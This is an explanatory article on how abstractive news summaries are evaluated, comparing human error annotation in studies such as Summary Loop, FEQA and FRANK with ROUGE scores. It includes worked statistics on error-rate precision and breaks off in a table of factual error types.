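# Human error annotation of abstractive summaries and its comparison with ROUGE

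## Summaries, errors and ROUGE scores

Automatic summarisation is the task of turning a text into a shorter one that keeps its main information. An extractive system copies passages from the original, usually whole sentences. An abstractive system writes its own sentences and may use words that appear nowhere in the original, as people usually do when they summarise. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) calls the extractive approach easier, because copied passages keep their grammar and most of their accuracy. Only an abstractive system can paraphrase or generalise, but the sentences it writes may be false or ungrammatical. One early model tested in the paper summarised an article in which Nigeria's newly elected president was confident that his administration could thwart criminals. The model missed the rare word "thwart" and wrote that the administration was confident of being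 able to "destabilize nigeria's economy".

In human error annotation, people read a system's summaries and mark the errors. This is slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on automatic scores, usually ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a system's summary shares with a human-written one. According to *References Matter* (2025), 79% of recent summarisation papers at three language-technology conferences use ROUGE. The second most common score, at 44%, is BERTScore, which compares words by similarity of meaning instead of spelling.

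Evaluating a summariser involves three texts: the source document, the system summary that the summariser produces from it, and a reference summary that a person wrote for the same source. Annotators look for false statements by comparing the system summary with the source. ROUGE measures the overlap between the system summary and the reference summary, without using the source.

### Four qualities of a summary

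People may want several different things from a summary, and a summary can have any of them while lacking another. Take this invented article:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge over the harbour for repairs. Engineers had found rust in its cables. The bridge will shut in June for eight months, and a free ferry will run in the meantime. The bakery beside the bridge will stay open.

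A good one-line summary would be "The council will close the bridge for eight months." Suppose the reporter left out that the bridge opened in 1962 and gave the wrong starting month for the closure, which really begins in July. Each summary below has exactly one fault.

| Summary | Covers the main news | Faithful to the article | True in the world | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery beside the bridge will stay open. | no | yes | yes | yes |
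| The council will close the bridge, which opened in 1962, for eight months. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The council will close the bridge for eight months from June. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The council will close the bridge for repairs will last eight months. | yes | yes | yes | no |

Coverage is the least settled of these qualities, because readers disagree about what matters. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but at least three of the five annotators agreed on only 0.63 important sentences per article on average. Giving them three questions that the summary had to answer raised the figure to only 1.39. A summary that omits something from the reference summary may therefore reflect another reasonable choice about what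 to include.

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, when the source supports everything in it. Whether those things are true is a separate question, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, kept the two apart. One of their articles concerns Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. Nothing in the article gives the year of the election, yet the journalist's own summary and one from a language model both put it in 2016. The date is correct, and by the definition above it is unfaithful. (The same model also renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is neither faithful nor true.)

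Researchers have not agreed on whether to count correct additions as errors. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that improve a summary, because human writers also use background knowledge, as when a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. In practice, this makes annotation harder. Annotators need only the source to check faithfulness, but checking truth takes outside research, for which Maynez and colleagues gave their annotators access to Wikipedia and Google Search. Annotators who are asked only whether a summary is "accurate" have to guess whether to check faithfulness or truth.

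Grammatical errors are usually the easiest to see, but good grammar is not evidence that a summary is faithful to its source. In *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019) found factual mistakes in grammatically correct text from a model that could copy source words. They attributed the mistakes to faulty jumps between parts of the article by the model's attention mechanism, which weights the source words at each step of writing.

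Some evaluators use different categories. Kryściński and colleagues had raters score relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, but not whether a summary is true of the world. Relevance corresponds to coverage and consistency to faithfulness. Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, not only their grammar. Coherence is how well the sentences work together, which hardly applies to a one-line summary.

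### How ROUGE works

The idea behind ROUGE came from machine translation, where researchers had begun using a measure called BLEU to score output by the word sequences it shared with human translations. Lin and Hovy tried a similar approach on summaries in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2003). They found that counts of shared single words tracked human evaluations surprisingly well, while applying BLEU directly did not always give good results. Lin (2004) then presented a family of such measures called ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation).

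An N-gram is a run of N consecutive words. ROUGE-N counts the N-grams that the system summary and the reference summary have in common, and it clips the counts, so that an N-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in either text. A summariser that repeats "ferry" ten times gets credit for one if the reference has one. In full:

- matches = the sum, over all distinct N-grams, of the smaller of two counts: occurrences in the system summary and occurrences in the reference summary
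- precision P = matches ÷ number of N-grams in the system summary
- recall R = matches ÷ number of N-grams in the reference summary
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision drops when the system summary adds material that is not in the reference, and recall drops when it omits material from the reference. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of this series replaces the number of matches, and the denominators are the two summaries' lengths in words.

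Suppose the reference for the bridge article is "the council will close the bridge for eight months" (nine words) and a system produces "the bridge will close for eight months" (seven words).

| Score | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 7 | 7/7 | 7/9 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-2 | 4 | 4/6 | 4/8 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 6 | 6/7 | 6/9 | 0.75 |

All seven words in the system's summary match words in the reference, which also has a second "the" that is unmatched. The shared pairs of adjacent words are "the bridge", "will close", "for eight" and "eight months", and the longest common subsequence is "the will close for eight months". Papers usually multiply the scores by 100, so this summary would get a ROUGE-1 of 88. When a source has several reference summaries, evaluators use either the best score or the average.

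ROUGE began as a recall measure. Recall alone favours long summaries, since a system that copied the entire source would miss few of the reference's words. Studies of neural summarisers, including that of See and colleagues, generally report F1.

ROUGE was meant as an inexpensive substitute for human judgments of how well a summary captures the content of a human-written one. Lin also intended the versions that count shared sequences of more than one word to estimate fluency, reasoning that longer shared sequences suggest well-formed text. The evidence that ROUGE works as a substitute came from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluation campaigns that supplied both summaries and human ratings of them. Kryściński and colleagues list the 2001, 2002 and 2003 rounds as the data for the early validation, and point out that conditions there differed substantially from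 those in which researchers now use the score. Most summarisers then were extractive, so misstatements of the source were less of a concern.

ROUGE's formulas don't use the source text, so no version of ROUGE can test faithfulness directly. A false word may lower the score if it replaces a word that appears in the reference, but a harmless synonym lowers it just as much because ROUGE counts only exact matches. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) also concludes that neither ROUGE nor BERTScore can detect factual inconsistencies.

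### Two news datasets and two older systems

Most studies that compare ROUGE with human readers use two collections of news. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, pairs stories from the two outlets' websites with the bullet-point highlights published with them. Other researchers first turned the highlights into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding a name in each. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) then restored the highlights to their original order to form summaries of several sentences. The version See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs and 11,490 test pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and summaries averaging 56.

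Narayan, Cohen and Lapata introduced the XSum dataset in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). It contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. They removed each article's professionally written opening sentence and used it as the reference summary. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23.

The collections differ most in how far their references depart from the article's wording. About 54% of the two-word sequences in CNN and DailyMail references do not occur in the article, compared with 83% in XSum. Copying from the article therefore gets higher ROUGE scores on CNN and DailyMail than on XSum. Narayan and colleagues tested a baseline that copies the start of each article, and its ROUGE-1 was 41 on DailyMail, 29 on CNN and 16 on XSum.

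The reference summaries in both datasets are flawed. Some CNN/DailyMail highlights give a few interesting details without summarizing the article. Others contain stray web page text, such as links to further stories, and Kryściński and colleagues estimated that flaws of this sort affect about 4% of the test set. XSum has a more serious problem. Each reference is the sentence the journalist wrote to open the article, so its facts often appear nowhere else in the article, and a system trained on such examples learns to add unsupported information. When Maynez and colleagues had 500 of these references checked against their articles, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported in 77% of them.

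Two summarisers recur in the annotation studies. Pointer-Generator with coverage, from See and colleagues, can either copy a word from the source or generate one from a fixed vocabulary, and it tracks the total attention each source word has received to avoid repetition. Bottom-Up, from *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018), adds a preliminary step that marks the source words likely to belong in a summary and blocks the copying of all others. In one of the paper's examples, the plain pointer-generator copies a sentence about Angela Merkel's Easter holiday, including her husband's name and profession, and Bottom-Up omits both details.

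These systems are designed to be abstractive, but they copy a great deal. Pointer-Generator with coverage reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human references. Its ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail was 39.5, slightly below the 40.3 that See and colleagues got by taking the first three sentences of every article. Bottom-Up scored 41.2.

Researchers had to compare systems using differences of that size. Kryściński and colleagues collected ten abstractive systems, all of which scored within two ROUGE-1 points of one another. They checked 200 randomly chosen abstractive summaries against the source articles for factual errors alone, and found errors in 60. Large language models, which now write summaries for search engines and other products, have shown that ROUGE scores can also differ from people's preferences. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) cites findings that people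 substantially preferred summaries from GPT-3, an early large language model, to those from older systems with higher ROUGE scores.

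## A blind annotation study of three news summarisers, step by step

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) presents a news summariser and includes a human annotation study. The paper's first author read 200 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of three systems, without knowing which system had written which, and recorded the errors in each summary and what the system had done to the source text. All three systems are older than today's large language models, so their error rates don't describe current systems. But the study is small enough to check by hand, and the system with the best ROUGE score made the most factual errors in it.

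### A summariser trained without reference summaries

Two of the systems, Pointer-Generator with coverage and Bottom-Up, learned from pairs of articles and reference summaries. The third, Summary Loop, was Laban and colleagues' own, and its training used articles alone. For each article, the training went through these steps:

1. A program blanks out 15 keywords throughout the article, choosing words that are frequent in it and rare in other articles.
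2. The summariser, built on the language model GPT-2, writes a summary within a length limit.
3. Another model uses the summary to fill in the blanks. The keyword score is the share it gets right, minus the share it gets right with no summary.
4. A further model scores fluency, meaning how probable the summary's wording is as news English.
5. The training adjusts the summariser to raise a total score, which is five times the keyword score plus the fluency score.

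Laban and colleagues subtract the no-summary share because the model could guess a third of the blanks from the surrounding text.

This training does not reward faithfulness, so a summary can contain the right keywords but connect them wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, the article reports that Chile's president, Sebastian Pinera, cancelled two summits after protests. When limited to 10 words, Summary Loop correctly wrote that Pinera had cancelled one of them, and the summary got a keyword score of 0.22. The 24-word version scored higher, at 0.33, even though it had Pinera saying that "Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit". Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the fluency score did not guarantee correct grammar either, because a likely sequence of words may not form a proper sentence.

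### Two errors and four techniques

The paper describes the sample as 200 randomly selected summaries, but its counts show that it used 200 per system. The annotator marked sentence compression in 194 of Summary Loop's summaries, for example. All the labels were binary, so a summary with three compressed sentences got the same single mark as a summary with one.

There were two labels for errors and four for techniques. The examples all come from Summary Loop's output.

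| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | The summary contradicts the source. | Religious weddings had fallen out of favour in Britain, but the summary had couples "opting for religious ceremonies". |
| Ungrammatical | At least one sentence is not properly constructed. | A statement that a patient was "in the exact same condition" as before became "She is the same condition." |
| Sentence compression | A summary sentence is a source sentence with words removed. | A sentence about consultants who "claim to work with politicians" to build leadership skills ended at "politicians". |
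| Sentence merging | Two or more source sentences become one. | Two sentences about a family's losses in a fire became "Diane McLean and her three kids had the clothes on their backs." |
| Novel sentence | The summary contains an original sentence. | Details from a property article became a sentence beginning "The Lake Garda home is a luxury villa with a view". |
| Entity manipulation | The summary changes or simplifies a name. | "Dr McLean" became "Diane McLean". |

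Applying these definitions takes judgment. Another example of entity manipulation in the paper comes from an article about a gadget that supposedly ages wine in hours. The summary attributes this claim to Joel Paglione, the entrepreneur behind the product, and the paper calls the use of his name correct. In the abridged article printed beside the summary, however, the claim is about the gadget and Paglione says nothing. A stricter annotator could have marked the summary inaccurate.

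Only one person made these judgments, so agreement between annotators cannot be measured. The annotator was also an author of the paper, with an interest in how Summary Loop compared with the other two. Hiding the systems' names reduces the risk of favouritism, though a reader may still recognise a system by its style. "Inaccurate" covers only summaries that contradict the source, not those that add something the source never mentions, so the share of unfaithful summaries could be higher than the share marked inaccurate.

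### The error rates beside ROUGE

| System | ROUGE-1 | Inaccurate | Ungrammatical | Technique labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 39.5 | 11% | 7% | 148 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.2 | 31% | 15% | 287 |
| Summary Loop | 37.7 | 24% | 18% | 425 |

Bottom-Up had the highest ROUGE-1 score and nearly three times Pointer-Generator's share of inaccurate summaries. Sampling error does not explain its ROUGE lead, since the scores come from the whole test set and have a margin of error of at most 0.3 points. Anyone choosing between those two systems by ROUGE would have picked the one that misstated its sources more often. Summary Loop had the lowest ROUGE-1 score but came between the other two on inaccuracy, so the ROUGE ranking was not simply the reverse of the accuracy ranking.

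A separate group had already found the same difference between Pointer-Generator and Bottom-Up. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had nine crowd workers check every sentence of 100 summaries from each system. They counted a summary as incorrect if any sentence contradicted the source or added information to it. By this wider definition, 8% of Pointer-Generator's summaries and 25% of Bottom-Up's were incorrect. In one source article, an England defender looked set to leave Liverpool, but in Bottom-Up's summary "england's premier league clubs" were set to leave instead. The 17-point gap is close to the 20 points in Laban and colleagues' study, and none of Falke and colleagues' annotators had a system of their own in the comparison, so it is unlikely that one annotator's habits produced the result.

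The published figures for the Summary Loop study vary slightly. The conference slides, *Summary Loop* (Laban, Canny and colleagues, 2020), report that 13% of Pointer-Generator's summaries, 32% of Bottom-Up's and 25% of Summary Loop's were inaccurate, and that 6%, 16% and 18% respectively were ungrammatical. The order of the systems is the same as in the paper.

### How precise are rates from 200 summaries?

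Another random 200 summaries would have given somewhat different rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to estimate how different. For a yes/no label with observed rate p in a sample of n, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For Pointer-Generator's inaccurate summaries, SE = √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 200) = 0.022, which gives an interval of 11% plus or minus 4.3 points.

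This formula is a little too confident when samples are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 100 items and found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely if an annotator finds no errors at all, because the interval then has no width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

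(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With 200 summaries the correction is small. The Wilson intervals for the paper's error rates are:

| System | Inaccurate | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 11% (7–16%) | 7% (4–11%) |
| Bottom-Up | 31% (25–38%) | 15% (11–21%) |
| Summary Loop | 24% (19–30%) | 18% (13–24%) |

These intervals account only for sampling variation. If the annotator consistently missed a certain kind of error, the true rate could be well outside them.

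To compare two systems, Miller computes z, the difference between their rates divided by its standard error, √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The 20-point gap in inaccuracy between Bottom-Up and Pointer-Generator has a standard error of 3.9 points, so z is about 5.1, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this large. The 7-point gap between Bottom-Up and Summary Loop has a standard error of 4.5 points, so z is about 1.6. The 95% interval for this gap runs from −2 to +16 points, so Bottom-Up's true rate of inaccurate summaries could be slightly lower than Summary Loop's or much higher. The study is therefore good evidence that Bottom-Up misstated its sources more often than Pointer-Generator, but weak evidence that it did so more often than Summary Loop.

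Testing many pairs of systems raises the odds that one gap will look significant by chance. Comparing three systems in pairs on two kinds of error takes six tests. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by six, which raises the required z from 1.96 to about 2.64. Bottom-Up's rate of ungrammatical summaries is 8 points higher than Pointer-Generator's. That gap has a z of 2.58, so it passes the ordinary test but just fails the corrected one. The same problem is common in rankings of language models. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction.

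The calculation for Bottom-Up and Summary Loop treats their samples as independent. If both systems summarised the same 200 articles, an evaluator can do better by comparing them article by article. Some articles are hard for every system, for instance because they quote many people, and a paired comparison removes this shared difficulty. Articles on which both systems fail, or neither does, then say nothing about which system is better. Only the articles on which one system fails and the other succeeds count, and the test statistic (from McNemar's test) is

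z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

where b is the number of articles on which only Bottom-Up was inaccurate and c is the number on which only Summary Loop was. The paper's percentages correspond to 62 inaccurate summaries for Bottom-Up and 48 for Summary Loop, so b − c is 14 whatever the overlap. If the two systems failed together on 15 articles, which is about what chance would produce, then b = 47, c = 33 and z is still 1.6. If they failed together on 30, then b = 32, c = 18 and z rises to 1.98, just enough for significance. The published totals do not show the overlap, so readers cannot run this test. An evaluator who releases the label for every article and system lets them do so at no extra annotation cost.

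Without pairing, the study would need a larger sample. Suppose the true rates were 31% and 24%. An annotator would need to read about 635 summaries from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### How copying lowers the error rate

Pointer-Generator made the fewest errors and changed the source text the least. In 39% of its summaries, the annotator found only copied sentences and none of the four techniques. Only 19% used any technique beyond compression. A copied sentence can mislead out of context, but it seldom contradicts its source article.

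Laban and colleagues use the technique labels to measure how each system did when it attempted something harder. For each technique, they report how many summaries contained it and how many of those had no errors, which they count as successes.

| Successes by technique | Pointer-Generator | Bottom-Up | Summary Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence compression | 86 of 110 (78%) | 96 of 177 (54%) | 118 of 194 (61%) |
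| Sentence merging | 13 of 27 (48%) | 29 of 65 (45%) | 71 of 121 (59%) |
| Novel sentence | 0 of 1 (0%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| Entity manipulation | 7 of 10 (70%) | 15 of 27 (56%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| All techniques | 106 of 148 (72%) | 144 of 287 (50%) | 249 of 425 (59%) |
| All except compression | 20 of 38 (53%) | 48 of 110 (44%) | 131 of 231 (57%) |

Pointer-Generator has a clear lead when all four techniques are included, but most of its labels are for compression, which is the easiest because deleting a clause usually leaves a correct sentence. Without compression, its success rate falls to 53%, slightly below Summary Loop's 57%. (The conference slides give 47% for Bottom-Up on this measure, but the counts in the paper give 44%.) Thirty-eight labels are too few to show which of the two systems was better at the harder techniques. Pointer-Generator rarely used those techniques,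 so its low error rate is not evidence of unusual skill at rewriting.

The paper also counts a technique as successful only if the whole summary is free of errors, so a mistake in the last sentence turns a good merge in the first into a failure. For example, the summary of the property article opens with a sentence about the villa on Lake Garda, which is the paper's example of a well-made novel sentence, but ends with the fragment "For about 18 million Euros." By the paper's definition, the fragment makes the summary ungrammatical, so the novel sentence would count as a failure. Longer summaries are more likely to fail under this rule because they have more places for an error. To measure the technique's own success rate, the annotator would have to judge each rewritten sentence separately.

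The same rule also shows how many summaries had an error of either kind, which the error rates leave out. Summary Loop compressed a sentence in 194 summaries, and 118 of those were free of errors, so the other 76, or 38% of its 200 summaries, had at least one. The same subtraction gives at least 81 summaries, or about 40%, for Bottom-Up, and at least 24, or 12%, for Pointer-Generator. Summary Loop was less often inaccurate than Bottom-Up in this sample, but its weaker grammar offset much of that advantage.

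In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) tested the effect of copying by excluding copied sentences. They found that 70% of Pointer-Generator's sentences and 26% of Bottom-Up's were either a complete source sentence or an unbroken piece of one. After removing these, they had crowd workers discard sentences that made no sense, then had annotators check 200 of the remaining sentences from each system against the source articles. The faithfulness score, which is the average share of annotators who called a sentence faithful, was 70% for Pointer-Generator and 64% for Bottom-Up.

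Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much copying affects the error rate, assuming that every copied sentence is faithful. Pointer-Generator rewrote 30% of its sentences and got about 30% of those wrong, so about 9% of all its sentences would be unfaithful. Bottom-Up rewrote 74% and got about 36% of those wrong, so about 27% of all its sentences would be unfaithful. The two systems were nearly equally reliable when they rewrote, and most of the difference in their overall error rates came from how often they rewrote.

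### What happens when a system merges sentences

Merging is harder than compression because the system has to choose material from separate sentences and connect it correctly. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) studied only merged sentences, from five systems including Pointer-Generator and Bottom-Up. They gave crowd workers six summary sentences for each of 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set, one from the reference summary and five from the systems. About four workers judged whether each sentence was faithful and grammatical, and how the system had combined its material.

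Lebanoff and colleagues used word overlap to find summary sentences that merged two article sentences. A program picked the article sentence most similar to the summary sentence by ROUGE, removed the shared words from the summary sentence, and looked for another article sentence that matched the remaining words. If it found one, it classed the summary sentence as merged and highlighted both article sentences for the workers. The researchers warn that a wrong highlight may have biased the workers' judgments.

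Averaged across the five systems, 38.3% of the merged sentences were unfaithful and 21.6% were ungrammatical. These averages give every system equal weight, although one contributed 16 sentences and another 171. Weighted by the number of sentences, the unfaithful share is about 43%. Deep Communicating Agents had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 41.7, and was the least faithful system, with 47% of its merged sentences judged faithful.

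The results depended heavily on how the system had joined the sentences:

| Method of merging | Faithful | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Joining parts of similar length | 83% | 87% |
| Joining a long part to a short one | 69% | 80% |
| Replacing a name, pronoun or description with one from the other sentence | 53% | 82% |
| Anything else | 25% | 68% |

Sentences with a replaced name were about as grammatical as the joined ones but much less faithful. The merging method probably also affects the comparison between systems. Pointer-Generator relied more than any other system on joining pieces of text. Its merged sentences were 77% faithful and Bottom-Up's 57%, a wider gap than Durmus and colleagues found for rewritten sentences in general.

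The exact percentages are uncertain. The Pointer-Generator figure is based on 37 sentences and could be off by as much as 14 points in either direction. The workers judged only 88% of the sentences from reference summaries to be faithful, which Lebanoff and colleagues attribute partly to low agreement between workers. The six sentences in each task also shared an article, so they were not independent observations. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage.

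### Measuring copying automatically

A human reader has to assign the technique labels, but a program can measure copying by matching the summary against the source. Laban and colleagues divided each summary into new words and spans copied from the article, and measured the length of each span.

| Text | Average copied span | Spans of 11 words or more | New words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 4.2 words | 9% | 9.8% |
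| Summary Loop | 7.8 words | 26% | 0.6% |
| Bottom-Up | 14.8 words | 57% | 1.3% |
| Pointer-Generator | 25.2 words | 84% | 1.0% |

Ranking the three systems by span length gives the same order as ranking them by technique label. Counting new words would have been misleading, because Summary Loop rearranged short pieces of the article and added almost no new words, the fewest of the three systems.

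Two other common measures are coverage and density. Coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that come from the source, not how much of the main news the summary includes. Density is the average length of the copied spans. A summary that shuffles the article's words has high coverage but low density, while one made of whole copied sentences is high on both.

Such measures help check claims that a new system is more faithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted the training examples in a headline dataset into four groups by how much the reference summaries copied. They trained the same summariser on each group and had three crowd workers judge its output for each of 200 articles. The version trained on the least copying took 50% of its words from the source and scored 72% for faithfulness. The version trained on the most copying took 87% of its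 words from the source and scored 89%, though the researchers had done nothing to improve its faithfulness except encourage it to copy.

Ladhak and colleagues then compared each new method with the faithfulness that these four plain versions would reach at the same level of copying, and called any improvement over that baseline effective faithfulness. One method, loss truncation, drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, since many of these contain unsupported statements. It raised faithfulness from 83% to 87%, but it also raised the share of copied words from 76% to 80%. A straight line between the two nearest plain versions gives about 88% faithfulness at that level of copying, so the apparent gain came from copying. Ladhak and colleagues also showed that the trade-off can be avoided. They trained a classifier to choose, from the four versions' output, the least copied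 summary that it classed as faithful. This reached 84% with only 65% of words copied, where the plain versions would score about 82%.

None of these measures shows whether a rewritten sentence is correct. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, propose a ratio that compares how far the system summary and the reference summary depart from the source's wording. They take the share of words in each summary that do not match the source, cube it to exaggerate differences between summaries that mostly copy, and divide the system's figure by the reference's. Using word pairs, they treated a ratio above 2 as a high risk of unsupported content, which flagged 22 of 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from a system called Pegasus. They did not check the flagged summaries against human labels. A good paraphrase would also get a high ratio if the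 reference summary copied heavily from the article, so a flag is at most a reason to have someone read the summary.

Large language models copy much less than the systems in Laban and colleagues' study. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) found that 83% of the words in nine such models' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles came from the source, in copied spans averaging 2.7 words. Newly commissioned human summaries were similar, at 81% and 2.1 words. Current models' accuracy therefore cannot come from copying long passages, as Pointer-Generator's did. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators rated summaries from five models and one human writer on scales from 1 to 5. The human summaries still scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, although the annotators found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent.

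## Deciding what counts as an error

Two careful annotators can disagree about a summary because they define errors differently. Before annotation starts, researchers have to decide which questions the annotators will answer, in what order, and how to treat doubtful cases. Published error rates for the same system differ by a factor of two or three, partly because of these decisions.

### Sense and grammar before faithfulness

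In a pilot study, Durmus and colleagues found that crowd workers often disagreed about incoherent sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday." The sentence is grammatical, but a team cannot play itself, so it makes no claim that a worker could look up. If the article reports a 5-3 win for Chelsea, one worker may call the sentence faithful because the score is right, and another may call it unfaithful because the opponent is wrong.

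For the main study, Durmus and colleagues had workers follow a decision tree:

1. The worker sees the summary sentence without the source and marks it as meaningful or nonsensical. An incomplete sentence is nonsensical. A sentence with bad grammar is meaningful if the worker can still understand it.
2. If the sentence is meaningful, the worker marks it as grammatical or as having minor problems that a person could easily correct.
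3. A worker reads the source and marks the sentence as faithful or unfaithful, without using general knowledge.
4. If the sentence is unfaithful, the worker marks whether its information is missing from the source or conflicts with it.

Five workers judged whether each sentence made sense, and only sentences that at least four of them found meaningful could go on to the faithfulness check.

The order matters because checking faithfulness means comparing a claim with the source, and a meaningless sentence has no claim to check. Hiding the source at first also helps, since workers who have read the article may guess what a broken sentence was meant to say and overlook the fault. Judging sense was easier than judging faithfulness. For Bottom-Up's sentences, an average of 89% of workers chose the majority answer about sense, compared with 76% for faithfulness.

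Workers filter out nonsense first, so the faithfulness score covers only the sentences that made sense. On XSum, workers found 66% of Pointer-Generator's sentences meaningful, and its faithfulness score on those was 40%. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that 27% of its sentences were both meaningful and faithful. For BERTSum, a summariser built on the pretrained language model BERT, the figures were 90% and 61%, or about 55% together. BERTSum leads by 20 points on faithfulness alone and by about 28 points if nonsense counts as a failure. A study that uses this tree should report both scores.

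### Three rules for unsupported statements

Once a sentence makes sense, the annotator compares it with the source. Maynez and colleagues count as an error any part of a summary that the source does not support, but they accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source. They call an error intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source. For the article about Zac Goldsmith's selection, one model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival and Boris Johnson as the mayor. An extrinsic error adds material that is not in the source, as when another model named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith".

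The last step of the tree used by Durmus and colleagues divides errors differently, by whether the source contradicts the statement or contains no information about it. The two divisions are independent, as some faulty summaries of the invented article about a bridge show. In that article, the bridge will close in June for eight months because engineers found rust in its cables, and a free ferry will run in the meantime.

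| | The source contradicts it | The source does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The ferry will shut for eight months. | The engineers will run the ferry. |
| Extrinsic | The bridge will shut in September. | The bridge opened in 1962. |

The Summary Loop study used a rule that counts only contradictions. The ferry closure and the September date are errors under that rule, while all four statements are errors under the faithfulness rule. A third rule excuses an unsupported statement if it is true, so the 1962 date would not be an error if the bridge opened that year. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this rule, in which an extrinsic error must be both absent from the source and factually incorrect.

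The argument for counting only contradictions is that they are easy to prove, because the annotator can point to the passage that conflicts with the summary. This should make annotators agree more, but *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) found little difference. Three researchers marked errors in 240 texts that language models wrote from structured data, such as weather forecasts and phone specifications. Their error counts for each text agreed at 0.55 for contradictions and 0.53 for statements that the data could not settle, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

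The contradiction rule can miss most errors. In the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, all three annotators marked an extrinsic error in 63% to 72% of summaries, depending on the model, but an intrinsic error in only 17% to 20%. Some extrinsic errors also contradict the source. Even so, Durmus and colleagues found that information missing from the source was the more common fault in models trained on XSum, while information conflicting with the source was more common in models trained on CNN/DailyMail. A contradiction-only rule would therefore understate errors more for XSum models than for CNN/DailyMail models.

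Maynez and colleagues would accept true additions. They give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. A journalist who wrote "President Obama" would help the reader, but under the faithfulness rule this is an intrinsic error. They also point out that a summary for a particular audience should reflect what that audience knows.

Their own results support the stricter rule, at least for the models they tested. More than 90% of the extrinsic errors were factually false. Excusing true additions raised the share of acceptable summaries from 26.9% to 34.7% for BERTS2S, their best model, and from 24.7% to 27.3% for Pointer-Generator. However, the test was demanding. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed, and a single false detail was enough to fail it, even if its other additions were true. BERTS2S, which was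 pretrained on a large body of text, also made more true additions than the other models. Current models are pretrained on far more text, so their additions may be true more often.

An evaluator does not have to choose one rule in advance. Maynez and colleagues first had annotators mark everything unsupported, then had the 1,869 flagged summaries checked for truth. Adding the decision tree's question about contradiction would give the error rate under all three rules from the same set of annotations. The truth check is the expensive part, but it can wait until the evaluator knows how many additions there are, and there may be few. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) marked 3,312 errors in 180 summaries of basketball games that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B wrote from play-by-play data. Only about 1% of the errors were statements that could be neither confirmed nor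 refuted from the game data.

### Seven types of factual error

A developer who wants to fix a summariser needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted factual errors into seven types and used them to annotate the FRANK collection of summaries. Their examples all refer to a short text about vaccines, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and complete successful trials. They think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready before the end of the year, although trials have begun.

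| Type | What is wrong | Example |
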